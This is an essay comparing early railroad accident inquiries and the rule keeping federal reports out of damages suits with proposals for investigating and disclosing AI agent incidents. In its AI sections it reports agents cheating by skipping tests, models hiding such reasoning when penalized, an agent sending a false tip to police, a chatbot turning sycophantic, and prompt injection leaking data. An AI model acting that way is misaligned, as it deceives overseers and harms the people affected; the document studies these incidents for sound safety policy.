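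The Commission had telegraphed orders to leave the wreckage alone, but almost all of it was gone within a day, before more of the Commission's investigators arrived on September 3. Wrecking crews had hauled away the locomotive, piled the remains of the sleeping cars beside the track and burned them in a dozen or more bonfires. One of Belnap's inspectors, F. A. Howard, had reached the wreck early on the first day, examined it and released it to the railroad, and Belnap said the railroad had not defied the orders. Anyone with a later question about the cars had to rely largely on what Howard and the witnesses remembered or had written down.

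Getting witnesses was easier. Belnap had subpoena power, and he notified the railroad's president that he expected everyone who could explain the wreck to attend the hearing. McChord presided and invited the state commission to sit with him. But the county coroner had already ordered the main employees held and was about to open a closed inquest. An engineman in that position had good reason to blame the brakes or say as little as possible.

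On the day of the wreck, one of the railroad's vice presidents commented on the engineman's speed in the fog. That was a fair point, but the vice president didn't mention the signals. These were old "banjo" signals, which showed a colored disk behind a small round window and were harder to see than a moving arm. According to the same newspaper report, the state commission had twice advised the railroad to get rid of them.

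McChord also telegraphed the Pullman Company, which ran the sleeping cars, to ask how many of its cars were wooden and how many were steel. The answer could help explain why the collision killed so many people, though not why the trains had collided. Investigators need to ask what caused both the collision and the deaths, because a railroad might have been able to replace its wooden cars sooner than it could prevent every collision.

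The coroner and the Commission came to different conclusions about the same wreck. The coroner found that the engineman had approached the danger signal at a reckless speed, and that the conductor of the standing train should have moved off at once and left a competent flagman behind. The Commission agreed that the crews had been negligent and reckless, but its report, as quoted in *Man Failure* (1913), an article in the New Zealand newspaper the Dominion, also found that "'man failure' in this case began high up in official authority". The report listed the railroad's directors, including J. Pierpont Morgan and William Rockefeller, and warned them that they could not escape legal responsibility for safety by delegating it to officials, and that they would be to blame if the government had to pass special legislation.

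The Commission was right to look above the crew, since an engineman does not choose the signals or order the cars. But blaming a board of directors can be as uninformative as blaming a flagman. To know what to change, another railroad needs a more specific finding than "the directors failed," such as that the signals were hard to read in fog or that the rules let trains run too fast for the signals.

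### Western Springs

An earlier inquiry produced much more specific findings. On July 14, 1912, at Western Springs, Illinois, a fast mail train ran past a stop signal in fog and hit a standing passenger train, killing 13 people. Belnap wrote the Interstate Commerce Commission's *Report of Accident on the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad* (1912), which the Commission printed a month later. He found that the accident was "caused primarily" by the flagman of the standing train, who had not gone back far enough to warn the mail train. He also described several other faults, most of which only the managers could have fixed.

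| What went wrong | Evidence | Who could have changed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The flagman placed his warning torpedoes, small explosives that go off under a train's wheels, only about 1,200 feet back | In a test, a man walked 2,277 feet in six minutes | The flagman; managers, by setting a minimum distance |
| The flagman used two torpedoes, which meant caution, when one would have meant stop | His own testimony | The flagman |
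| The mail train passed a stop signal at 50 to 60 miles an hour | Crew testimony | The engineman; managers, by limiting speed in fog |
| The signal operator reported the track clear while a train stood just past her signal | The rule required this report once a train was 150 feet past | Managers |
| There was no distant signal to give early warning of a stop signal | Inspection of the line | Managers, who were installing them |
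| The rear sleeping car, where all the dead passengers had been, was wooden | Inspection of the wreck | The companies that owned and ran the cars |

The walking test was clever and easy to run, but it proved less than Belnap thought when he called it conclusive. The operator testified that the flagman had walked back toward her tower, turned around when she showed a clear signal, and then come back again. If so, he spent part of his time walking the wrong way because of the signal, and the man in the test presumably did not.

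Belnap's finding about the distance holds up better. The mail train's conductor thought it had slowed to about 30 miles an hour when it hit. If it was doing 50 to 60 at the torpedoes and braked evenly from there, it would have needed roughly 1,600 to 1,900 feet to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The warning at 1,200 feet therefore came too late, and one at 2,277 feet would probably have been early enough, so the flagman's mistake did matter. But a distant signal or a firm speed limit in fog might also have prevented the collision. The only apparent reason to call the flagman's mistake the "primary" cause is that it alone broke a rule.

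Illinois held its own inquiry, and Belnap used its testimony in his report. F. C. Rice, an inspector for the railroad, testified that excessive speed caused 75 to 80 percent of recent catastrophes, but gave no source for the figure. He blamed the public because passengers chose the fastest trains. Belnap replied that passengers would leave a railroad they knew to be unsafe, and that only the managers had the facts. He added that if Rice's figure was correct, managers could prevent most of these disasters. A newspaper story headed *Fix Blame on Flagman* then printed Belnap's conclusion without that condition, which made Rice's figure look like a federal finding.

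*Commission Make Public Finding in Burlington Inquiry*, another newspaper report, gives the Illinois commissioners' three causes as the public's demand for dangerously fast trains, the government's demand for fast mail, and the railroads' willingness to go along with both. The commissioners blamed no single employee. They favored automatic block signals over hand-operated signals.

### Whether discipline would have been enough

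The two sides mostly agreed on the facts. The Commission itself had told Congress that failures by signalmen and enginemen caused most avoidable accidents. The two sides disagreed over whether the remedy was better employees or a system in which one employee's mistake would kill fewer people.

The railroads had a serious argument that more equipment would cost a great deal and people would still have to maintain and obey it. The signals had worked in all three collisions, at Stamford, Western Springs and North Haven. Each time, the engineman of the next train went past a danger signal behind the standing train. McChord conceded that some of the worst collisions had happened on lines with block signals. *Bad Collisions on Best Railroads* (1936), a letter to the trade journal *Railway Signaling* signed V. P. O., put the case well. It argued that old-fashioned discipline combined with education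 "has never yet been tested to its utmost", and that millions of dollars spent on them might do as much good as millions spent on machinery.

Stamford is the best evidence for this view. Dougherty had worked 265 days as an engineman, nearly all of them in yards or on slow freight trains, and only two in fast passenger service before the day of the collision. He had never used that type of locomotive before those two days. None of the traveling engineers whom the railroad employed to instruct enginemen had ridden with him, though one warned him that the brakes were not holding and told him to start braking early. Dougherty testified that this was the only instruction he received.

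Better training could well have saved the six passengers. The warning signal was visible from 1,847 feet away, but Dougherty said he did not see it until he was about 300 feet away. The air-brake inspector thought an engineman who braked as soon as the signal came into view would have had ample room to stop. Dougherty could not train himself or assign himself to an easier train, so if a lack of training contributed to the deaths, the managers who had not provided it were also responsible.

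The Western Springs collision is stronger evidence against the discipline argument. The mail train's engineman, who was killed, had worked as an engineer since 1888, and the railroad had reprimanded or suspended him three times for failing to observe signals. Perhaps it should have dismissed him, but that probably would not have solved the problem, because two other fast trains had run past the same signal at danger that morning, just before his. Both enginemen saw the signal but could not stop in time. The Interstate Commerce Commission said this was not uncommon in bad weather.

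It was also unclear whether managers wanted their rules obeyed. The railroad expected its enginemen to keep to schedule in fog, although one testified that the schedule was too fast for those conditions. McChord described another collision, after which a trainmaster testified that he had known that crews habitually ignored a braking rule. In McChord's account, railroads punished rule-breaking mostly when it ended in disaster. This partly supports V. P. O., since discipline that managers apply only after a wreck has not had a proper test. It also means that a report blaming "disobedience of rules" could be accurate but misleading if everybody on the line had been disobeying the rule for years.

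Even excellent enginemen would have missed some signals. At the Illinois inquiry, the chairman cited a New York Central train that passed 256 signals in 162 minutes, or one every 38 seconds. Rice doubted that anyone could watch them all and manage an engine properly. If enginemen missed only one signal in 100,000 and 20 such trains ran each day, an engineman would miss a signal about every 20 days. Most of the missed signals would show clear, so missing them would do no harm, but eventually someone would miss one that did not show clear. Training can lower the error rate, but only some kind of backup can make the remaining errors survivable.

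V. P. O. accepted much of this, but complained in the letter that the Commission's report on a 1935 collision blamed the flagman as much as the engineman, which "does not get us anywhere". He said everyone had known for 40 years how hard it was to make flagmen walk back when a bright signal was already protecting the train, and he asked why the railroad had let the engineman work for 14 hours. He also thought the New Haven reports might have been unfairly severe. He considered the commissioner who held those hearings a sharp lawyer who probably knew little about running trains. The complaint about the 1935 report suggests that federal investigators could still settle for the obvious culprit a quarter of a century after the Act.

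The Commission continued to blame individual employees. *Railroad Blames Engineer for Wreck; He Saw No Signals* reported that after a 1916 New York Central wreck at Amherst, Ohio, a railroad official said the engineman had passed a stop signal, while the engineman said he saw no signals. Borland (1921), the head of the Commission's Bureau of Safety, reported that the direct cause of a 1921 collision at Porter, Indiana, that killed 37 people was an engineman's failure to obey a signal. But the Commission increasingly kept the remedy separate from the blame. Its 1920 summary of a collision near Schenectady, quoted in *1920 — June 9, rear-end passenger and express trains collision near Schenectady, NY*, called for automatic train control for when an engineman misses a signal.

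### What an AI investigator would need to collect

When an AI agent causes harm, the evidence is mostly digital, and several companies may each hold part of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered in use. Cognitive errors are failures in the agent's processing, such as misreading a request. A cognitive error is usually the last step before the harm, like an engineman passing a stop signal, and system and contextual factors help explain why it happened.

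Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools so that they can test such explanations. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) add organizational evidence about who changed the design after release, which safeguards the company had documented, and who approved what. The table groups this evidence by who usually holds it.

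| Evidence | Usual holder | How it gets lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity logs: instructions, replies, reasoning text and actions | The company running the agent; the developer too, if the model runs on its servers | Routine deletion; logs that record only part of a session |
| Exact model version and settings | The developer | An update replaces it, sometimes under the same name |
| System prompt and scaffolding | The company that built the product | Staff edit them and keep no old copies |
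| Training records and test results | The developer | Nobody wrote them down, or the people who understood them left |
| Tool records, including the web pages and messages the agent received | Outside companies and website owners | Pages change; owners delete records without knowing that they matter |
| Staff testimony and internal messages | Current and former employees | Memories fade; messages delete themselves |

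A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company adds to every session. Scaffolding is the ordinary software around the model, which passes it information and carries out its actions. Either can cause an incident on its own. For example, a coding agent may leave a bug in place because the scaffolding cut off part of an error message before it reached the model.

The division matters most when the developer, the business running the agent and the owner of a tool are separate companies. In the false homicide tip, Anthropic had the transcript, while the Philadelphia police had the tip in a spam folder that they could easily have emptied. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single company can see every sign of harm. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. An investigator who collected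 only the developer's logs could miss the harm.

Staff testimony can supply what records leave out, though it is easy to neglect when there are so many logs. At Stamford, the repair book recorded only that Dougherty had complained about his brakes and that a machinist had signed the page. Only a hearing established that the machinist did not know much about brakes. Similarly, an AI company's records might show that a safety review was completed, but only the reviewer could say whether it took a week or ten minutes.

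An agent's reasoning text, often called its chain of thought, can be very valuable evidence. In one OpenAI evaluation that Ezell and colleagues describe, this text clearly showed an agent's plan to cheat by skipping software tests. They also cite evidence that penalizing a model for such reasoning can lead it to hide the behavior instead. So investigators should treat the text as a claim to compare with the recorded actions, roughly as the Commission treated Dougherty's account of his brakes. They would also need to know whether the developer had trained the model in a way that made the text less reliable.

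### Why rerunning the model may not reproduce the event

Investigators of an AI incident need preserved evidence, as railroad investigators need wreckage, because giving the model the same instructions often fails to reproduce what happened.

A language model usually picks each word partly at random from candidates with different probabilities. When an agent is rerun, one different word early on can send it to a different web page, after which the rerun has little in common with the original. If a run involves 200 choices and the agent has a 99 percent chance of repeating each one, the chance of repeating the whole run is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13 percent.

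Switching off the random choice of words helps to reproduce an output but may not be enough. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with how a server groups its users' requests. When two words are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks.

The developer may also have updated the model since the incident, and a web page the agent read may be gone. Rerunning the agent on the live internet could repeat the harm, for instance by sending the police a second false tip. To test safely, investigators need recordings of what each tool returned during the original run, which they can play back to the model.

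Rare failures are also hard to reproduce. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 runs on average, there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 reruns will all look normal. Investigators would need about 3,000 reruns to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior even once. A company that reported it could not reproduce the problem in 50 runs would have shown very little.

An AI investigator who has the original model, prompt and tool recordings can change one thing at a time and run each version thousands of times. Belnap could time a man walking along the track, but he could not rerun the collision with a distant signal in place. If the harmful action occurs in 40 of 1,000 runs with the original system prompt and in 2 of 1,000 with a different one, the prompt contributed to it. If removing one of the agent's tools also brings the rate down to 2 in 1,000, the tool contributed as well,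 and choosing one of them as "the cause" would be as arbitrary as choosing a single cause was at Western Springs.

### Blaming the user or the prompt

AI companies can blame an incident on one person's mistake, much as railroads could blame a careless flagman. A company can say that a user gave a bad instruction or that somebody wrote a bad prompt, and this is often true. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, said that a change to the system prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. This seems adequate as an account of the immediate cause. An investigator would then want to know who could change the instructions of a live product, whether anybody else had to approve the change, and why no test caught the result.

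In the similar case of the false police tip, the prompt lacked an instruction about forms. Adding one is worthwhile, just as the Burlington railroad should have told its flagmen how far to walk. But nobody can list every harmful action in advance, so it is more important to find out why a model doing practice tasks could send anything to a live police website.

Finding the cause is harder when an attacker is involved. Suppose a prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or email) leads an agent to send a user's private data to a stranger. The attacker is morally to blame, but Ezell and colleagues would also count the developer's failure to screen the agent's input as a system factor and the malicious page as a contextual factor. People other than the attacker can fix both, which matters because an attacker won't follow safety recommendations.

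An inquiry can also end too early if investigators accept "the model made a mistake" as the cause. When OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, the model became excessively flattering. OpenAI suggested, without being certain, that several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone might together have caused the problem. To test that explanation, an investigator would need the records of each change and ideally the intermediate versions of the model. Without them, the investigator could do little more than describe the incident.

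Investigators should trace the causes of an incident back only so far. After almost any AI incident, they could conclude that the company was in too much of a hurry, and they might be right every time without helping anyone. A cause is more useful if the report can name the person or company able to change it and describe how to test whether the change works.

### What to keep, and for how long

Investigators can use only the records that companies kept before anyone knew there would be an investigation. In the cases of the false police tip and the access to outside systems in January, a company that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would have had nothing left to search. The EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems will require companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but that might have been too short for the January event, which took Anthropic at least that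 long to find.

A year is a more sensible minimum for keeping activity logs, including the output of the agent's tools. Developers should keep each released version of a model, with its settings and test results, for as long as anyone uses it and perhaps two years more. That allows a year to discover an incident and another to investigate it. Companies that write system prompts and scaffolding should keep dated copies for the same period. None of this is very expensive compared with training a model, although stored models need protection from theft.

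The main drawback of keeping logs is the risk to privacy. Logs contain people's medical questions, business plans and private messages, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that pseudonyms do not fully protect the people in them. A long retention period therefore needs limits on who can open the logs and why. A company could keep full transcripts only for agents that can act on outside systems, and much less from ordinary conversations. Some evidence would be lost, since people can also come to harm in conversation. The company would therefore need to save the transcript of a conversation as soon as someone complained about it.

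Once a company suspects an incident, it should stop routine deletion of everything connected with it, including staff messages. It should also quickly ask outside website owners and tool providers to save their records, because they may not know anything happened. The company should resume deletion only after the investigator has copied the evidence and agreed in writing. At North Haven, Howard had less than a day to choose between keeping the wreckage and letting the trains run. Someone investigating an AI incident can usually copy the records and let the company carry on.

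## Publishing findings and keeping them out of damages suits

The Commission could publish its findings on the cause of a wreck, but nobody could present them to a jury in a damages suit. Congress had required the railroads to disclose their accidents and, in return, barred the use of those disclosures in such suits. For example, a widow suing a railroad could buy the federal accident bulletin for five cents, but her lawyer could not read from it in court.

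### How the rule changed between 1901 and 1910

The inadmissibility rule was fairly narrow at first. In 1901 the U.S. Congress barred the use of a monthly report only "against such railroad so making such report". If trains from two companies collided and the first company's report blamed the second, an injured passenger could not use that report against the first company. The rule did not stop her from using it against the second, though the ordinary restrictions on hearsay (statements made outside the courtroom) still applied.

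In 1910 Congress dropped those words, so nobody could use a report against anyone in a damages suit. It also extended the rule to the Commission's own reports, which was the bigger change. A railroad's monthly report came from an interested party, so a plaintiff probably lost little without it. The Commission's report came from people with no stake in the suit who had examined the wreck and questioned the crew under oath, so it was often the best account available. A railroad that the Commission had cleared could not show the report to the jury either.

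The rule covered only suits for damages and did not restrict prosecutors, legislators or newspapers. Congress reworded it in 1994, and it is now section 20903 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages* (2014). Federal investigators still publish under it. The cover of the Federal Railroad Administration's *Headquarters Assigned Accident Investigation Report HQ-2008-25*, on an accident at Cottage Grove, Minnesota, carries the railroad's name, BNSF, and a notice that nobody may use the report in a damages suit.

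### What an injured person could still use

The 1910 rule mentioned reports but not testimony, measurements or a railroad's internal papers, and railroads spent decades arguing that it covered those as well.

One of these arguments followed a crash in January 1953, when a train ran through the bumping block at the end of its track in Union Station, Washington. The Commission held four days of hearings, which filled more than 400 pages of transcript, and then issued a 15-page report. In the lawsuit that followed, all parties agreed that the report was inadmissible. Two railroads argued that nobody could use the transcript to challenge a witness either. The Pennsylvania Railroad wanted the same protection for statements it had taken from its own employees, because it had gathered them to prepare its monthly report. Pullman, which had built one of the coaches, disagreed.

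In *Yanick v. Pennsylvania Railroad* (1961), Judge Zavatt of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York mostly sided with Pullman. Lawyers could use what a witness had told the Commission or the railroad to refresh his memory at trial, or to confront him if he contradicted it. But nobody could use testimony in which the Commission's investigators gave their opinions.

So the rule excluded 15 pages and left most of the other 400 available for limited purposes. Under the evidence rules of the time, lawyers could use an earlier statement to attack a witness's credibility if the witness testified, but they generally could not use it to prove that the earlier version was true.

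Later courts kept the rule narrow. Jose Villa, an assistant foreman, was working on BNSF track in 1999 when a hydraulic spike puller kicked back and hit him in the stomach. BNSF recorded the injury on an internal form that contained much the same information as its report to the government, and argued that the form deserved the same protection. In *Villa v. Burlington Northern and Santa Fe Railway Company* (2005), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit rejected that argument, calling section 20903 a "narrow statutory privilege" that only Congress could widen, and upheld a verdict of $703,268 for Villa.

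Internal papers could also help a railroad. In *Lewis v. Baker* (1975), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against a brakeman who said he had jumped from a rolling freight car because its brake failed. Penn Central had produced an inspection report that two employees made less than four hours after the accident. The brakeman could not question either employee, because one had since died and the other was beyond the reach of a subpoena. The court still allowed the report as a routine business record, partly because Penn Central used such inspections to prepare its reports to the Commission.

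These decisions answer much of the complaint that the rule deprived injured people of their evidence, but they came late. The railroad cases Judge Zavatt discussed date from 1938 onward, and they conflict. In 1952 the Utah Supreme Court ordered a railroad to hand over its crew's statements, and a year later a federal court in Pennsylvania reached the opposite result. Someone suing over a 1912 wreck could not have been confident of getting such statements.

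An injured brakeman also might not have had the money to establish the facts again. The published report helped even though it was inadmissible. A lawyer who read the Stamford report would have learned about the machinist who signed the repair book and the inspector who measured the pistons, and could have called both men as witnesses.

### How the findings reached the public

The Commission's main publication was its quarterly accident bulletin. *Railroad accidents. Accident bulletin 42* (1912), from the Interstate Commerce Commission, covered the last three months of 1911 in 32 pages. Railroads then averaged about 3,000 collisions and derailments a quarter, so most wrecks could appear only as part of a total. The bulletins grouped these totals by cause, which made them better for comparing hazards than for comparing companies. Some hazards were covered in detail. The Commission's *Accident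 bulletin, showing collisions and derailments of trains and casualties to persons* (1903) listed coupling accidents by day and night, with the employee's age and, if he had worked less than a year, his length of experience.

The bulletins described the more prominent wrecks and gave a cause for each, but McChord explained that until June 1911 those causes came from the railroads. This was a serious flaw in the bulletins' first ten years, and readers could easily miss it. A newspaper story called *Accidents on Railroads* summarized nineteen bulletins and claimed that the Commission's report "fixes blame for many collisions". It attributed 70 percent of the collisions, and 80 percent of the deaths in them, to neglect by trainmen and enginemen. The railroads' managers had supplied those causes, but the newspaper presented them as federal findings against the employees.

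The same story reported only 24 accidents from negligence by overworked employees. That figure is probably much too low, since a manager explaining a collision had little reason to stress that he had kept the crew on duty for 30 hours. McChord suspected that lack of rest caused many of the errors that railroads reported as misread or forgotten orders.

From July 1911, the bulletins carried summaries of the Interstate Commerce Commission's own investigations instead of the railroads' accounts. The Commission also printed separate reports, which named the company. It put the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy in the title of its report on the Western Springs accident.

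By 1920 its safety chief was naming railroads in their own trade press. In July of that year the Railway Signal Engineer complained in an editorial that the Commission's block-signal statistics did not show which practices were good and which were bad. W. P. Borland replied in the next issue, in Railway Signal Engineer's *Non-Automatic Blocks and Accident Records*, that much of this information was already in the published investigations, and that railroads should be the first to examine their own practices. He attached a table of collisions since 1915, with the railroad, place, casualties and cause of each. The Rock Island appeared four times. (It was a large railroad, so a fair comparison would have needed its mileage and traffic.)

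Borland's details were more useful than his list of names. On December 22, 1919, at Huntsville, Missouri, a passenger train on the Wabash hit a freight train after averaging 50 miles an hour through an occupied block. The passenger train's crew had a caution card, which let them enter an occupied block if they kept the train under control. The railroad's rules normally gave a passenger train the block to itself, with an exception for "equally good reasons", but its staff had issued nearly 40 caution cards a day that month. A superintendent at another railroad could read this and check how many caution cards his own staff issued.

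Some people in the railroad industry favored publicity about accidents. In February 1901, a few weeks before Congress passed the first reporting law, *A Noteworthy Suburban Passenger Service* (1901), in the trade journal Railway Age, praised the Erie Railroad for giving the press exact details of a wreck at Greenville, Pennsylvania. The article said that withholding information about casualties usually did a railroad more harm than good.

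Other railroad people used the published reports to argue against the Commission. A paper in Railway Signaling in December 1924 reexamined collisions that the Commission had cited in favor of automatic train control, and argued that the equipment would have prevented far fewer accidents than its supporters expected. The critics could make this argument only because the Commission had published its cases.

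### Whether protection bought candor

The usual argument for an inadmissibility rule is that people tell investigators more when their answers cannot be used against them in a lawsuit. The rule could also speed up publication. The Commission issued its Union Station report 19 days after the hearings ended, and it might have taken longer if lawyers had fought over every sentence that a jury might see.

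The railroad record is weak evidence that protecting reports from use in damages suits makes companies more candid. Managers withheld facts under the 1901 rule even though it protected the companies that filed the reports. Perhaps they feared that a frank report would still show a plaintiff's lawyer where to look. In 1910 Congress widened the protection and gave the Commission subpoena power in the same law, so nobody can tell how much of the better information after 1911 came from the protection, though the subpoena power seems the more likely explanation.

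Judge Zavatt doubted the candor argument too. He thought railroads would keep investigating their accidents because they hoped to find facts in their favor and had other uses for the results. He thought a better explanation for the ban on official reports was that jurors might defer to a government agency instead of deciding the case themselves. That is a good reason to exclude an investigator's opinion about fault. But as he recognized, it does not explain why Congress protected the railroads' own reports, since jurors were unlikely to defer to a railroad.

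Evidence of the fear of liability is better in other industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including rail, and finds that people and companies commonly give this fear as a main reason for not reporting. In a survey the paper cites, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. These are only stated intentions, but it is believable that such protection would increase reporting.

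Companies may also stop putting their findings in writing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes companies suppressing the results of cyberattack investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An inadmissibility rule like the railroads' would do little to prevent this, because it protects only the report to the government and leaves the company's internal investigation available to plaintiffs. A legislature could protect the internal investigation too, but injured people would then lose the evidence that made the railroad rule tolerable for them.

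Legal consequences can also improve safety. Wei and Heim cite a finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general, who can sue them, cut consumers' identity-theft complaints by about 10 percent. The threat of being sued may have led companies to take more care. Heavy protection for reports could make them franker but reduce some of that benefit.

### California's reversal of the railroad rule

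California did nearly the opposite for AI. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, so a journalist who requests one will not get it. According to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. CalMatters (2025) reported that even legislators may therefore receive a redacted copy.

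California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but that exemption does not by itself stop a court from ordering a company to give its copy to someone suing it, so a jury may still see the report. The railroad law let the public read investigation reports but kept them from juries. California's approach is worse for learning because other developers cannot read about the failure. It may not make companies much more candid either, since those that fear lawsuits still have reason to write as little as possible.

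From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information. Aggregation works best with many reports, and California's high reporting threshold will probably produce few. If developers file three reports in a year and newspapers have already covered two of the incidents, the office can either publish details that effectively identify the companies or print something too vague to use. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, recommends categories broad enough that each contains a sufficient number of reports, but with only three reports, a single category may have to cover every incident.

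### Separating reports from liability

Several proposals would give AI companies legal protection in return for disclosure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protections or regulatory "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near misses. An earlier think tank proposal, IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, recommended "liability safe harbors" for developers who share information that could increase their legal exposure.

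These phrases can mean very different things. An inadmissibility rule keeps one document out of a trial, and the plaintiff may still win, as Villa did. A safe harbor could remove the company's liability altogether. The railroad precedent supports only the inadmissibility rule, and even that rule needs some changes for AI.

An AI company controls far more of the evidence about an incident than a railroad did. Passengers saw the wreck at Western Springs, and a plaintiff could have repeated the walking test with a watch and a measuring tape. Somebody harmed by an AI agent may not know that an agent was involved, and cannot rerun the model without the developer's help. If the report is both secret and inadmissible, that person may never learn enough to sue. A legislature that makes AI reports inadmissible should therefore also require the findings to be published.

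The law should also state explicitly that logs, transcripts, internal reviews and staff testimony remain available to plaintiffs. The 1910 Act did not address the railroad equivalents of these records, and railroads were still litigating over them in 2005. Otherwise, an AI company might attach its whole internal investigation to the report and claim that everything in it was protected, much as the Pennsylvania Railroad did with its employees' statements.

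Test results need separate treatment. An investigator who reruns an agent with different system prompts may find that one of them contributed to the harm. The plaintiff probably cannot produce that evidence any other way, so a court should be able to hear it, even if it may not hear the investigator's view of who was at fault. Aviation law offers some precedent. Congress passed an almost identical rule for federal aviation accident reports, but in 1951 a federal appeals court allowed an investigator's report because it contained only his observations, as Judge Zavatt noted in *Yanick*.

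### Three ways to publish

An investigator that cannot order changes depends on others to press the company to make them. McChord expected "merciless publicity" to create that pressure. The strongest objection to confidential reporting is that if a developer refuses a sensible recommendation, customers, insurers and legislators will not know, and so cannot hold the refusal against it.

Confidentiality does not guarantee good reporting. NASA's confidential system for aviation has received more than two million reports, but the railroad version, which NASA also runs, had attracted only 23 of about 800 American railroads by 2022. Wei and Heim note that some left because they thought it ineffective, and expect that AI developers, who compete fiercely and share little about their models, could be just as hard to recruit. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting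 Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI privately exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats, but details of how they use it are unclear.

Full publication also has risks. A detailed account of how an agent broke out of a test could help an attacker, whereas a railroad report could not help anybody cause a second collision. The table compares what the public might have learned under three designs about the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, if a public investigator had handled the case.

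| Design | What the public would learn | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full publication at once | Anthropic's name, its instructions to the model, the transcript, and how the police website handled the tip | Attackers and pranksters learn the details before anyone has fixed the problem |
| Delayed publication with trade secrets removed | The company, the cause and the recommendation, without details of the website's filter or Anthropic's test software | Somebody has to decide what counts as a secret |
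| Confidential report with a public summary | That an AI agent sent false information to a public body | Nobody outside can check the cause or press for a remedy |

Delayed publication seems the best choice for serious incidents. The investigator could announce the incident and the company's name at once, privately warn other developers who might have the same flaw, and publish the full findings after about 90 days, the time security researchers often allow for fixing software flaws. The deadline should be firm, because a company could always say it needed more time.

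The investigator should decide what to remove from the published version, after hearing the company's reasons. If the company decided, it would be tempted to treat embarrassing facts as trade secrets. The exact training method might be a real secret, but the fact that nobody had reviewed the agent's permissions is not, and other companies need to know it. The published version should at least mark each removal and give the general reason for it.

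Near misses are better suited to confidential reports with public summaries. They will probably far outnumber serious incidents, so the summaries can be specific without identifying anyone, and companies can easily hide them if disclosure would be damaging. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that European aviation law already combines mandatory reporting with the removal of identifying details and non-punitive treatment of the people who report. The investigator would need the power to reclassify reports so that a company could not keep a serious incident confidential by reporting it as a near miss.

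## Getting recommendations adopted without power to order them

After the Commission published a recommendation, each railroad decided for itself whether to pay for it. The Commission wanted railroads to use block signals, replace wooden passenger cars with steel ones, and stop rails from breaking. Railroads eventually made a lot of progress on all three. But they were already adding block signals and buying steel cars before federal inspectors investigated their first wreck in June 1911, so accident inquiries deserve little credit for the early gains.

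### Block signals

The block-signal bill that the Commission sent Congress in 1903 was fairly mild. The text, which the Railroad Gazette printed in January 1904, would have let the Commission order a railroad to use the block system on a quarter of its passenger lines, then half, then three quarters, and all of them by January 1, 1909. The railroad would have chosen which lines to equip first and what kind of signals to use. For lines that earned at least $1,500 a mile each year from passengers, express parcels and mail, the Commission could have set an earlier deadline of January 1907.

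Congress asked for a study instead, and the results appeared in the Interstate Commerce Commission's *Block-Signal Systems and Appliances for the Automatic Control of Railway Trains* (1907). Railroads were using the block system on 48,743 miles of line, about a fifth of the national total. Only 6,827 of those had automatic signals, which passing trains set through an electric current in the rails. On nearly all the rest, operators telegraphed each other before letting a train into the next section.

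By 1911 the total had reached 76,410 miles, according to McChord, a rise of 57 percent in five years. No federal law required the increase, and most of it came before the inspectors began work. The 1910 Act doesn't explain the growth either, because railroads were already adding miles at about this rate. In 1906, 25 companies added more than 5,000 miles, and over the next five years the average was about 5,500 miles a year.

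Some of the growth was compulsory, since states could order signals even though the Commission could not. Louisiana's railroad commission, for example, made one company install automatic signals on about 40 miles of line for $147,097.

The cost depended heavily on the type of signal and on how many operators a railroad already employed. These figures come from the 1907 report.

| System | First cost | Running cost |
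| --- | --- | --- |
| Telegraph block, using existing station operators | About $30 a mile for a wire and up to $75 a station for a signal | On one railroad, less than 5 percent more in operators' wages |
| Telegraph block, with new signal cabins every 3 miles | About $167 a mile | $400 to $500 a mile each year |
| Automatic signals on double track | $1,500 to $3,000 a mile | $75 to $125 per signal each year |

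On a busy line, block signals could pay for themselves. Trains could run at full speed two minutes apart instead of the five to ten minutes the old rules required, so a railroad could run more trains and put off building extra tracks. One company told the Interstate Commerce Commission that its collision expenses had fallen 45 percent between 1896 and 1906, even though traffic had grown a great deal.

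A quiet branch line gained much less from the block system. If it earned $1,500 a mile from passengers and needed new cabins and signalmen, their running costs would have taken 27 to 33 percent of that income. The only specific reasons managers gave for not adopting the system were that some lines had very few passengers and "financial inability", which was surely true for some lines.

Expense was a less convincing reason for the other railroads to delay. A railroad could start using the block system cheaply by giving the work to operators it already had, and some that had called the system too expensive adopted it soon after a collision on their own line. They could presumably have afforded it a year earlier. The Commission thought most of the slow companies were just putting off the expense until they had no choice.

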